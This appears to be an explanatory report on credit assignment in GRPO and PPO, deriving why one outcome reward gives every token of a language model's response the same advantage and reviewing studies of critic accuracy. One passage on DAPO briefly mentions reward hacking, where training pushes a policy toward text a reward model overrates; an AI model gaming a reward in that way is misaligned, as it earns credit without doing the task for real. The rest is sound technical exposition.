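# Uniform advantages in GRPO and PPO: how one reward is spread over every token of a response

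## Background: training a language model on the reward for a whole response

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, a scoring rule rates the result, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make highly rated behaviour more probable. A large language model acts by producing text. Developers use reinforcement learning late in training, after the model has learned to predict text from a large corpus, to make it more helpful to users or better at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. This report covers two reinforcement learning algorithms. Researchers at OpenAI published Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) in 2017, and the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in 2024. Both usually start from a single score for a complete answer and have to turn it into an adjustment for every word in that answer.

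### Text generation as a series of choices

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The sampling software draws one token at random according to those probabilities and appends it to the text. This process repeats until the software draws a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. Each text generated this way during training is called a response, or rollout.

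Reinforcement learning is older than language models and has its own vocabulary, which Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, map onto text. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probability distribution over next tokens. Appending a given token to a given string always produces the same new string, so all the chance in a response comes from the model's own probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, and its logarithm is therefore a sum:

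$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training changes.

Suppose a prompt asks for 17 × 24 and the model responds, "Okay, 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, so the answer is 408." Each token in the response is an action, and the reward arrives only after the last one. Language-model training usually drops the discounting common in other uses of reinforcement learning, where later rewards count for less. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the score is for the whole text, so there is no principled reason to give its early tokens less weight.

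### Where the reward comes from

An outcome reward is a single score for a whole response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second neural network, the reward model, on those choices. In the standard formulation, the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ for prompt $x$ is $\sigma(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l))$, where $R$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If $y_w$ scores one point higher than $y_l$, this probability is about 73 percent. Once trained, the reward model scores new responses without human input.

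When a task has a definite answer, a short program can score the responses. A team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University used such a program in *DAPO* (2025), a training system for mathematical reasoning. A response gets a reward of +1 if its final answer is equivalent to the reference answer and −1 if it is not. The team rewrote its problems so that every answer was an integer, because integers are easier to parse reliably than formulas. It avoided a reward model because of reward hacking, in which training drives the policy towards text that the reward model overrates. However, the program checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches the correct answer through two mistakes that cancel gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

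The subject matter does not determine which kind of reward developers use. GRPO first appeared in a paper about mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which used a trained reward model to score responses. Many systems also apply a small penalty at each token for moving the model's probabilities away from those of a frozen earlier copy. *DAPO* omits this penalty on the grounds that learning to reason at length takes the model far from its starting point anyway.

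### One training step

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. The current model generates several responses to each prompt, and the responses to one prompt form a group. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 responses per question and capped each at 1,024 tokens. The *DAPO* run sampled 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and capped each response at 20,480 tokens.

Suppose the system samples eight responses to the multiplication problem and six are correct. Each correct response gets a reward of 1, and each incorrect one gets 0. The system then subtracts a baseline from each reward. The baseline is the reward one would expect before seeing the response, and the group's mean reward, 0.75, can serve as that baseline. The difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better or worse a response did than expected. Here the advantage is 0.25 for a correct response and −0.75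 for an incorrect one.

The system then changes the parameters so as to raise the log-probabilities of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lower those in responses with a negative one. The basic rule is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. For one response with reward $R$ and baseline $b$, the update direction is

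$$\hat g=(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$ is the score gradient of one token, the direction in parameter space that makes that token more likely at that point in the text. The advantage stands outside the sum, so it multiplies all the score gradients alike. (Practical systems also divide by some measure of length or batch size, a choice with consequences of its own.)

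The formula follows from the goal of training, which is to maximise the average reward over all the responses the model might produce. That average is the sum of each response's probability times its reward, and it has far too many terms to compute. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so we can rewrite the gradient of the sum as an average over responses drawn from the model and estimate it from a sample.

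Long before large language models, Williams studied small networks of random units in which a single reward was "broadcast" to every unit. In his version for tasks with many steps, one reward at the end multiplies the sum of the score gradients from all the steps. He showed that, with a common learning rate, the average update points exactly along the gradient of expected reward. But the update from any one response is a noisy estimate of that gradient, and it may push many individual tokens the wrong way.

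A standard refinement multiplies the gradient of each action's log-probability by the sum of only the rewards that come after the action, since an action cannot influence earlier rewards. In a game that gives rewards along the way, the gradients for early and late moves can then be multiplied by different sums. When a text receives a single reward at the end, every token comes before that reward, so every token's gradient is still multiplied by the same number.

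### Why subtracting a baseline leaves the average unchanged

Subtracting 0.75 from every reward does not change what the model learns on average, because the subtracted constant multiplies a score gradient whose average is zero. Suppose the model has only two candidate tokens at some position, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a single parameter, the log-odds of the likelier token, sets these probabilities. The score gradient for this parameter is +0.2 when the model samples the likelier token and −0.8 when it samples the other, so the average is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

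The same cancellation holds for a vocabulary of any size. Probabilities have to sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so any change that adds probability to some tokens takes it from others. In symbols, with $s$ for the state and $a$ for a candidate token:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

A baseline adds zero to the average update, provided that it does not depend on which token the model samples. The group mean slightly violates this condition because it includes the response's own reward. A leave-one-out baseline, which is the mean reward of the other responses in the group, satisfies it. Lambert finds that the two versions differ only by a constant factor. In a group of eight, using the group mean instead of the leave-one-out baseline multiplies the average update by 7/8 and leaves its direction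 unchanged.

The baseline does reduce the noise in the update. Without it, the six correct responses in the example have a weight of 1 and the two incorrect ones a weight of 0, so the mean square of the weights is 0.75. Subtracting the baseline lowers the mean square to about 0.19, and the noise shrinks by a similar proportion if score gradients are roughly the same size in correct and incorrect responses. An incorrect response, which has no effect on the model without a baseline, now pushes its own tokens down three times as hard as a correct response pushes its tokens up.

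### Reusing responses: PPO's ratio and clipping

Generating long responses is slow, so developers would like to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the batch comes from a model that is already slightly out of date. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that repeated plain updates on the same data often change the policy so much as to wreck it. Their remedy starts from a ratio, computed for each token, between its probability under the current parameters and its probability when the old model produced it:

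$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

For every token the ratio starts at 1. A value of 1.1 means that the token has become 10 percent more probable since sampling. PPO then maximises, averaged over tokens, the quantity

$$\min\big(\rho_tA_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage, $\varepsilon$ is the clip range, commonly 0.2, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearest end of that range. While all ratios equal 1, the gradient is the REINFORCE gradient with $A_t$ as the weight.

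*DAPO* illustrates clipping with a numerical example. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.01 and the token has a positive advantage, updates can raise that probability to 0.012 before the ratio reaches 1.2. The clipped quantity then stops changing, and the token adds nothing more to the gradient. Its probability can still rise above 0.012, because updates from other tokens change the same parameters. For a token that started at 0.9, the corresponding bound is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restrains its rise. *DAPO* argues that this asymmetry holds back rare but useful tokens, and it widens the upper range from 0.2 to 0.28, which moves the rare token's bound from 0.012 to 0.0128.

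When the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below the lower clipping bound instead, so the gradient stops pushing the rare token's probability down once it reaches 0.008. If a token's probability has risen despite a negative advantage, or fallen despite a positive one, the gradient still pushes it back, however far the ratio is from 1.

The original evidence for clipping comes from simulated robotics. Schulman and colleagues trained policies on seven tasks and scored them on a scale where 0 was a random policy and 1 was the best result. A clip range of 0.2 averaged 0.82, ranges of 0.1 and 0.3 did somewhat worse, and training with no clip or other penalty averaged −0.39, mostly because of a collapse on one task. For a language model, the effect of clipping depends on how many updates the developers make on each batch. *DeepSeekMath* made only one, so the ratio was still 1 when the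 update was computed and clipping had no effect. *DAPO* made 16. In both cases, the advantage alone determines the direction in which the objective pushes a token's probability, and clipping only limits how far the objective encourages it to move.

### The critic, and why GRPO does without one

A group mean is a single baseline for a whole response, but PPO usually uses a baseline that can change from token to token. This baseline comes from a critic, or value function, which is a second network that takes the prompt and the tokens so far and estimates the reward still to come. In the multiplication example, a good critic might estimate a reward of 0.75 before the first token and lower that estimate sharply if the response claimed that 17 × 20 is 320, showing where the response went wrong. The critic learns alongside the model, in the simplest version by reducing the squared difference between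 its estimates and the rewards that responses later receive. In principle, PPO can therefore give different tokens of one response different advantages.

*DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, so it adds a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when usually only the last token receives a score. Shen and colleagues add that the yes-or-no rewards common in reasoning tasks give the critic noisy targets, which can destabilise PPO. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but uses the group's average reward as the baseline. It divides each response's advantage by the spread of rewards in the group and assigns the result to every token of that response.

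A model can learn from a signal this coarse. The *DAPO* system used only an answer check and a penalty on overlong responses as rewards, and it raised a base model's score from near 0 to 50 percent on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek's researchers had worried in *DeepSeekMath* that a reward only at the end might be neither sufficient nor efficient for complex mathematics, and they also tried scoring each reasoning step.

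The sample response above opened with "Okay", and the answer would very probably have been 408 without it. An incidental token is one that had no effect on the reward, given the text before it, and a long response can contain a great many. REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline multiplies the score gradient of "Okay" by 0.25, the same factor it applies to the digits of 340. How does sharing one factor across all tokens affect the incidental ones?

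## How one advantage reaches every token in GRPO and PPO

### The GRPO advantage, step by step

GRPO multiplies the score gradients of "Okay" and of the digits in 340 by the same number because the only reward comes after the last token and it uses a single average as the baseline for the whole response. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives the algorithm from these two choices.

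Let $r_{i,t}$ be the reward that response $i$ receives after its token $t$. The return from position $t$ is the sum of the rewards from there to the end. With an outcome reward $R_i$ and no discounting, every term in that sum is zero except the last:

$$U_{i,t}=\sum_{k=t}^{T_i} r_{i,k}=0+\cdots+0+R_i=R_i$$

So the return from the first token equals the return from the last. (Discounting would break the pattern. If each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.999, a token 1,000 positions before the end would have a return of only 0.37 times the reward.)

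GRPO then subtracts the mean reward of the $G$ responses in the group:

$$A_{i,t}=R_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

Nothing on the right-hand side depends on $t$, so every token in the response has the same advantage.

Suppose four responses to one prompt earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so each token in the two correct responses has an advantage of 0.5 and each token in the two incorrect ones has an advantage of −0.5. The advantage is broadcast, which means every token in a response gets the full value. If a correct response had 200 tokens and the advantage were divided evenly among them, each would get only 0.0025.

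GRPO as DeepSeek published it also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here that is 0.5, so the advantages become 1 and −1. In the earlier group of eight, with six correct responses, 0.25 and −0.75 become about 0.58 and −1.73. The division changes the relative weight of different prompts, which is a separate source of bias, but every token in a response still has the same advantage because the whole group is divided by one number. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt's rewards contribute nothing to the update in that step.

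The group mean estimates the chance of success before the model has written anything. Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025) point out in *GRPO-λ* that this estimate gets worse further into a response. Once a response has claimed that 17 × 20 is 320, its chance of ending correctly might be 0.1, but GRPO still compares its reward with the group mean of 0.75. They call this a bias, and it is one if the aim is to estimate the value of each partial response. But using even a poor estimate as a baseline doesn't change the average gradient.

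### One action or many

Researchers sometimes describe a whole response as a single action, chosen once and rewarded once, and sometimes treat each token as an action. With a single final reward, the choice makes no difference to the gradient. Jang (2026), in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, gives the derivation. In the one-action version, the reward multiplies the gradient of the whole response's log-probability:

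$$\hat g_{\text{one}}=R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=R\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In the many-action version, each token's score gradient is multiplied by the return from that token onwards. Each of these returns equals $R$, so the sum is the same as in the single-action version. Subtracting the same baseline from $R$ in both versions keeps the two sums equal.

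Leave-one-out REINFORCE, which has no critic, also gives every token of a response the same advantage. In the group of four, that advantage is 2/3 for correct responses and −2/3 for incorrect ones, which is 4/3 times GRPO's advantages before division by the standard deviation. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) classes both this method and GRPO as algorithms that weight all the tokens of a response equally.

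Treating the whole response as one action and treating each token as a separate action give the same gradient estimate when the only reward comes at the end. With intermediate rewards, the per-token estimate is less noisy because it leaves out the rewards that came before each token. Jang had claimed on a podcast that treating tokens as separate actions makes the estimate noisier, and published the note to correct this.

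Clipping each token separately also differs from clipping the response as a whole, once the model has moved away from the version that produced the responses. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 0.1 percent more probable, every token's ratio is 1.001, well inside PPO's clip range. The whole response's ratio is the product of these, about 2.7, which a rule that clipped whole responses would clip.

The many-action view also leaves room for a baseline that changes from token to token, such as the one from PPO's critic.

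### PPO: uniform weights as a limiting case

PPO computes its advantages from the critic's estimates by a method called generalized advantage estimation. It starts with the temporal-difference error, which measures how far each step departs from what the critic expected:

$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate of the reward still to come before token $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and the estimate after the final token is zero. The advantage adds up the errors from position $t$ onwards and gives less weight to the more distant ones:

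$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}$$

The setting $\lambda$ ranges from 0 to 1. Shen and colleagues explain that a low value makes the advantage less noisy but more dependent on a critic that may be wrong, while a value of 1 relies on the reward actually received.

A small example shows how much $\lambda$ matters for incidental tokens. Imagine a four-token response to 17 × 24 made up of "Okay", "320", "so" and "388", which earns a reward of 0. Suppose that the critic is exactly right at every position. The chance of success is 0.75 until the model writes "320" and 0.10 after that. With no discounting, the advantages are:

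| Token | $V(s_t)$ | $\delta_t$ | $A_t$ at λ = 1 | $A_t$ at λ = 0.95 | $A_t$ at λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay" | 0.75 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.703 | 0 |
| "320" | 0.75 | −0.65 | −0.75 | −0.740 | −0.65 |
| "so" | 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.095 | 0 |
| "388" | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.100 | −0.10 |

At $\gamma=\lambda=1$ the intermediate estimates cancel in pairs and leave

$$A_t=R-V(s_t)$$

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *TPPO* that the advantages of two neighbouring tokens in PPO differ by exactly the change in the critic's estimate between them. If the estimate is the same at every token, every token has the same advantage, as in GRPO.

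But even this perfect critic gives "Okay" the same −0.75 as the mistake that follows it. The critic makes its estimate before the token appears, so the estimate cannot reflect the token's effect. At $\lambda=1$, a good critic reduces the penalty only on tokens after the mistake, not on the harmless ones before it. Every token's advantage is positive in a correct response as long as the critic's estimates stay below 1, and negative in an incorrect response as long as they stay above 0. Within those bounds, only a lower $\lambda$ can bring an incidental token's weight to zero in a single sample, and only if the critic correctly identifies which tokens changed the chance of success.

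Lowering $\lambda$ has a price in long responses. Collecting terms in the formula, with no discounting, gives

$$A_t=\Big[(1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}V(s_{t+l})+\lambda^{T-t}R\Big]-V(s_t)$$

The bracket is a weighted average of the critic's later estimates and the actual reward. At $\lambda=0.95$, the reward's weight for a token 100 steps before the end is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, and the critic's estimates make up the other 99.4 percent. If the critic's estimate is a constant $v$, that token's advantage is only $0.95^{100}(R-v)$, so early tokens get almost no training signal. A constant critic therefore gives every token the same advantage only at $\lambda=1$, and at lower values the advantage shrinks towards the start of the response.

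Recent training for reasoning tends to use $\gamma=\lambda=1$, which passes the reward to every token in full. Wang and colleagues use these values for the PPO runs in their main experiments. The PPO baseline in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) also uses them, following the earlier Open-Reasoner-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 projects.

Parthasarathi and colleagues use $\lambda$ in GRPO without adding a critic. They rearrange the sum of advantages and score gradients so that each temporal-difference error multiplies a weighted sum of earlier tokens' score gradients, with smaller weights for tokens further back. They then replace the error with GRPO's shared advantage. Because this advantage is the same for every token, a token's total weight depends on how many tokens follow it. At $\lambda=0.99$, a token far from the end can have almost 100 times the weight of the last one. Parthasarathi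 and colleagues report an average gain of more than 3 points over GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. The weights are no longer uniform, but an opening "Okay" gets one of the largest, so the gain cannot come from identifying the tokens that mattered.

In preference training, the advantage can also vary between tokens because PPO systems often include a penalty in each token's reward for drifting from the frozen earlier model. The return from position $t$ is then the final score minus all the penalties from $t$ onwards, so an early token's return includes more of the penalties than a late one's. GRPO's usual objective subtracts the penalty separately, outside the advantage, so the advantage is still the same for every token, even though the penalty's gradient differs between them. The penalty carries no information about which tokens made the answer good in either case.

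### How well critics judge unfinished answers

Whether PPO's advantages carry useful differences between tokens depends on the critic. Researchers can check a critic by stopping a response partway, having the model finish it many times from that point, and counting how often the answer is correct. This success rate directly estimates what the critic is supposed to predict.

In 2024, Kazemnejad and colleagues compared critics' estimates with success rates measured by continuing each partial solution many times, using models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on school and competition mathematics. The critics often misjudged partial solutions and barely beat random guessing when ranking alternative next steps. In the repeated continuations, most reasoning steps hardly changed the chance of success, and in one response they analysed, a single step made the difference. Replacing the critic with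 the measured success rates, and giving each reasoning step one advantage, beat standard PPO and GRPO in their tests and reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the time.

More recent studies find the same weakness in newer models. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on competition mathematics. It measured success rates at 19 points within each of 64 responses, using at least 128 continuations per point. The measured rates often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points while the critic's estimates barely changed. During training, the critic got better at distinguishing successful responses from unsuccessful ones, but its estimates varied less within each response.

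They trace this partly to the critic's loss. Every position in a response has the same target, $R$, and the mean squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

where $v_t$ is the critic's estimate at position $t$ and $\bar v$ is its average over the response. The second part is the variance of the estimates. If an incorrect response gets estimates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is about 0.36. Estimates of 0.5 throughout would give 0.25, although the falling sequence may describe the response much better.

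The identity is exact, but it does not by itself explain why the critic's estimates are flat. Over enough responses, squared error is still smallest when each estimate equals the true chance of success, however much that chance varies within a response. The pull towards flat estimates dominates only if the critic has too little data, or too little ability to tell similar texts apart, to learn the true differences. This fits the second cause that Li and colleagues propose, which is that neighbouring positions share nearly all their text and so produce nearly the same update to the critic.

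To fix this, they train the critic at only three or four widely spaced positions per response. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.6 to 45.6 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 50.5 percent for an 8-billion-parameter one. On the smaller model, a critic trained at three random positions did slightly worse than the ordinary critic, so using fewer positions was not enough to produce the gain.

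Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic's estimate moves in the right direction by comparing it with measured success rates at nine points per response. In a PPO run with an 8-billion-parameter model, the critic got the direction right 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 percent at the last, which is no better than chance. In one response, the false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the measured success rate by 99 percentage points, but the critic's estimate rose by about 4.

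The same paper derives a formula that makes the idea of an incidental token precise. For a reward of 0 or 1, Bayes' rule gives

$$\operatorname{logit}V(s_{t+1})-\operatorname{logit}V(s_t)=\log\frac{\Pr(y_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{\Pr(y_t\mid s_t,R=0)}$$

where $V$ now stands for the true chance of success and the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A token changes the odds by the ratio of its frequency in continuations that succeed to its frequency in continuations that fail. In the table above, "320" takes the odds from 3 to 1 down to 1 to 9, which means that it is 27 times as common in failures. "Okay" is equally common in both and leaves the odds alone.

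Wang and colleagues built a critic that adds up such changes in the odds token by token, and it improved average mathematics scores over PPO by 7.0 and 8.4 points on two model sizes. With the language model held fixed, the new critic got the direction right for individual stretches of text 52.7 percent of the time, against 50.7 percent for a standard critic trained with the same loss. That difference seems too small to explain the gain in scores. Better estimates of the overall level, and smoother training, may account for much of it. The scores also need to be read with caution, because Li and colleagues report 48.5 percent for ordinary PPO on the same 8-billion-parameter model and nearly the same benchmarks, where Wang and colleagues report 37.5 percent. The two papers used different training problems, and the 11-point gap between their PPO baselines is larger than either gain.

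Weaker evidence from two other papers supports the same conclusion. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that critics' accuracy on partial solutions varied sharply with the random seed at every model size tried. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows two responses in which the critic's estimate did not fall at the step containing the error.

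If ordinary critics add little within a response, removing their per-token estimates should barely hurt performance. *SPPO* (2026) replaces them with a single estimate made from the prompt alone, so every token in the response shares the same advantage. Across prompts, these estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with measured success rates, so the critic had learned something about which problems were hard. In Wang and colleagues' tests with eight responses per prompt, this uniform version of PPO scored 35.6 and 38.0 percent on the two model sizes, compared with 34.6 and 37.5 for ordinary PPO and 35.4 and 38.5 for GRPO. At $\lambda=1$, then, PPO as usually trained gives the tokens of a response nearly equal weights, and the small differences between them are close to noise.

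### Does a shared advantage narrow the update?

With the shared advantage outside the sum over tokens, Mishra and colleagues write the GRPO gradient for one prompt as

$$\hat g=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\psi_i,\qquad \psi_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

Each response contributes one direction, $\psi_i$, and one number, the advantage, which scales or reverses that direction. Moving the model's parameters along $\psi_i$ would make the whole response more likely. Some researchers argue that this confines the gradient to very few directions.

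To test the idea, they trained Nemotron-4B, a model from NVIDIA, on grade-school word problems from GSM8K, with groups of 2, 4 and 8 responses and three random seeds. Every 50 updates, they stacked the responses' contributions to the gradient of selected layers as the rows of a matrix and computed its effective rank, $(\sum_i\sigma_i)^2/\sum_i\sigma_i^2$. The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values, which measure the strength of the matrix's independent directions. The effective rank is 3 when there are three equally strong directions and near 1 when one direction dominates. The measured effective rank was about 2 for every group size.

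This workshop paper uses one model and one dataset, and its measurement supports less than it claims. A matrix cannot have a higher rank than it has rows, so with groups of two, an effective rank of 2 is the maximum and cannot be a sign of collapse. With groups of four and eight the maximum is higher, so the low effective rank there does show that the contributions are alike.

The paper does not show that uniform credit is the cause. If each token had its own advantage, a response would still contribute only one row to the matrix, with different weights inside it, and the same ceiling would apply. Responses to the same word problem also tend to resemble one another, which could produce similar rows however credit is assigned, and the paper suggests that this clustering plays a part. Separating the two explanations would require a run with token-level advantages, which the paper does not include.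 Larger groups still learned faster in the experiment, so the extra responses were useful.

### Is this just supervised fine-tuning?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, draw a more sweeping conclusion from uniform credit. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train a model to make given texts more likely. In the filtered, iterative kind, the model writes the texts itself, a checker discards the wrong ones, and the cycle repeats. They argue that GRPO reduces to this because of two assumptions: that a state is just the text so far, and that all tokens share the reward equally. (They describe the reward as split among the tokens. GRPO copies the advantage, and any division by length comes from the way it averages the loss.)

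Their derivation splits the responses in a group into correct and incorrect ones. Correct responses all have the same positive advantage and incorrect ones the same negative advantage, so the objective becomes a weighted sum, and maximizing it raises the likelihood of the correct responses and lowers that of the incorrect ones. The algebra holds if clipping is inactive and the drift penalty is left out.

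The method that Samineni and colleagues match to GRPO is reinforcement learning by any usual definition, so calling it supervised fine-tuning is misleading. Ordinary filtered fine-tuning never trains on wrong answers, whereas this version lowers their likelihood. It samples responses from the current model and weights correct ones by 0.5 and incorrect ones by −0.5. For rewards of 1 and 0, those weights are $R-0.5$. Apart from skipping groups in which all the rewards agree, this is REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of 0.5.

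The argument would also hold without uniform credit. REINFORCE always takes the form of a weighted log-likelihood, so with a separate advantage for each token it would still be fine-tuning, with a separate weight for each token. The first assumption, which defines the state as the text so far, does not make a response a single indivisible choice. Measured success rates rise and fall as a response grows, so it is a sequence of better and worse decisions that training could learn from. GRPO's advantage ignores that sequence, and PPO's critic mostly fails to track it.

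The experiments still show that the exact weights mattered little on GSM8K, where Qwen3-8B reached 92.1 percent with GRPO, 91.8 with PPO and 91.5 with the fixed weights. The scores were this close even though, in a group with six correct responses out of eight, GRPO weights each incorrect response three times as heavily as each correct one, while the fixed scheme weights them equally.

The choice of method mattered more on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 71.4 percent with GRPO, 65.9 with the fixed weights and 53.6 when trained only on correct responses, which is what filtered fine-tuning normally means. With a model a third of that size, training only on correct responses did better than GRPO, scoring 44.0 percent to GRPO's 37.7. For the larger model, at least, lowering the probability of wrong answers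 helped considerably, even though it pushed down every token in them by the same factor, including the tokens in correct steps.

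## What a shared advantage does to a single token

When an answer is wrong, GRPO makes its correct steps less likely along with its mistakes. But steps similar to the correct ones also appear in right answers, where training makes them more likely. So the effect of a shared advantage on a token in one response can be quite different from its average effect over many responses.

### From one response to the average

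Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, $a$ with probability $p$ and $a'$ with probability $1-p$. Let $z$ be the logit of $a$, which here equals its log-odds. The derivative of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ if the model samples $a$ and $-p$ if it samples $a'$. The response's push on $z$ is this derivative multiplied by the response's advantage. When the advantage is positive, the push favours whichever token the model sampled, whether or not that token helped earn the reward.

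To get the average push, let $Q(a)$ be the chance of success when the model writes $a$ and then continues as it normally would, and let $B$ be the baseline. The model samples $a$ with probability $p$ and $a'$ with probability $1-p$, so

$$\mathbb E[\text{push}]=p(1-p)\,[Q(a)-B]-(1-p)\,p\,[Q(a')-B]=p(1-p)\,[Q(a)-Q(a')]$$

The baseline cancels, so the average push on a token is the difference it makes to the chance of success, multiplied by a factor that is largest when the model is equally likely to choose the token or not. An incidental token makes no difference to the chance of success, so its average push is zero.

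With a full vocabulary, the average push on the logit of $a$ is $\pi(a)\,[Q(a)-V]$, where $V$ is the chance of success before the model picks a token. Mishra and colleagues derive the general version, which is that for a given token, the return minus the value of the text so far averages to that token's own advantage. They also warn that a successful response reinforces "irrelevant preamble and filler" as strongly as the step that solved the problem. Both statements are correct, since the warning is about the weights in one response and the derivation is about the average.

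Whether a token becomes more likely on average always depends on how it compares with what the model would otherwise have written. A bland opening can become more likely on average if some of its alternatives lower the reward, for example by starting the answer in a format that the checker cannot read. Training is right to favour the opening in that case, because it helps the response earn reward.

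If a token is incidental, meaning the reward does not depend on the choice, the average push is the average score gradient times the average of whatever number the algorithm computes from the rewards. The average score gradient is zero, so the average push is also zero, even if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation. This argument fails if the weight depends on something that the token does affect, such as the length of the response.

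### How much noise is left

Take a phrase such as "Let me think" and treat it as one token. The model writes it with probability 0.3 and succeeds 60 percent of the time with or without it. With a baseline of 0.6, there are four possible outcomes:

| Response | Share of responses | Advantage | Score gradient | Push on the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase, correct | 0.18 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.28 |
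| Phrase, incorrect | 0.12 | −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.42 |
| No phrase, correct | 0.42 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.12 |
| No phrase, incorrect | 0.28 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.18 |

One correct response that contains the phrase pushes the phrase's logit up by 0.28. Multiplying each push by the share of responses that produce it gives +0.05, −0.05, −0.05 and +0.05, which add up to zero. In total, correct responses without the phrase lower the logit as much as correct responses with the phrase raise it.

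A real batch won't contain these outcomes in exactly these proportions. The push from a single response has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7\times0.6\times0.4}$, or about 0.224. Dividing this by $\sqrt n$ gives the standard error of an average over $n$ responses. The standard error is about 0.056 for 16 responses and 0.0025 for 8,192, the number in one batch of the *DAPO* run.

Now suppose the phrase does raise the chance of success, by 5 percentage points. The average push becomes 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.0105. In one group of 16 responses, that is less than a fifth of the standard error, so the push would have the right sign only about 57 percent of the time, and a useful phrase would be almost indistinguishable from a useless one. The push reaches two standard errors at about 1,800 responses and exceeds four at 8,192, where the two kinds of phrase are easy to tell apart.

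This calculation assumes that every sampled response makes the choice after exactly the same text. In practice, only the 16 responses in a group share a prompt, and they soon diverge. A token deep inside a long response usually follows text that no other response repeats, so there is only one sample of that exact choice. Any further averaging depends on the network using the same parameters in similar contexts. If it uses much the same parameters to write "Let me think" in a thousand different problems, the updates from those problems partly cancel. The proof doesn't guarantee this, and how much it happens has to be measured.

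The shared baseline also adds noise. After the false claim that 17 × 20 is 320, nine responses in ten fail with an advantage of −0.75, and each failure lowers the probability of whatever filler the response contains. These updates still cancel on average across the different fillers, but the mean squared advantage is 0.51, compared with 0.09 if the baseline were the true chance of success, 0.1.

### Equal advantages, unequal updates

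Tokens that share an advantage $A$ can still get different updates, because the gradient on a sampled token's own logit is $A(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the probability the model gave that token. With an advantage of 0.25, the gradient is 0.175 for a token with probability 0.3 and 0.0025 for one with probability 0.99. A reward therefore has little effect on a token the model was already almost certain of, such as "is" after "the answer".

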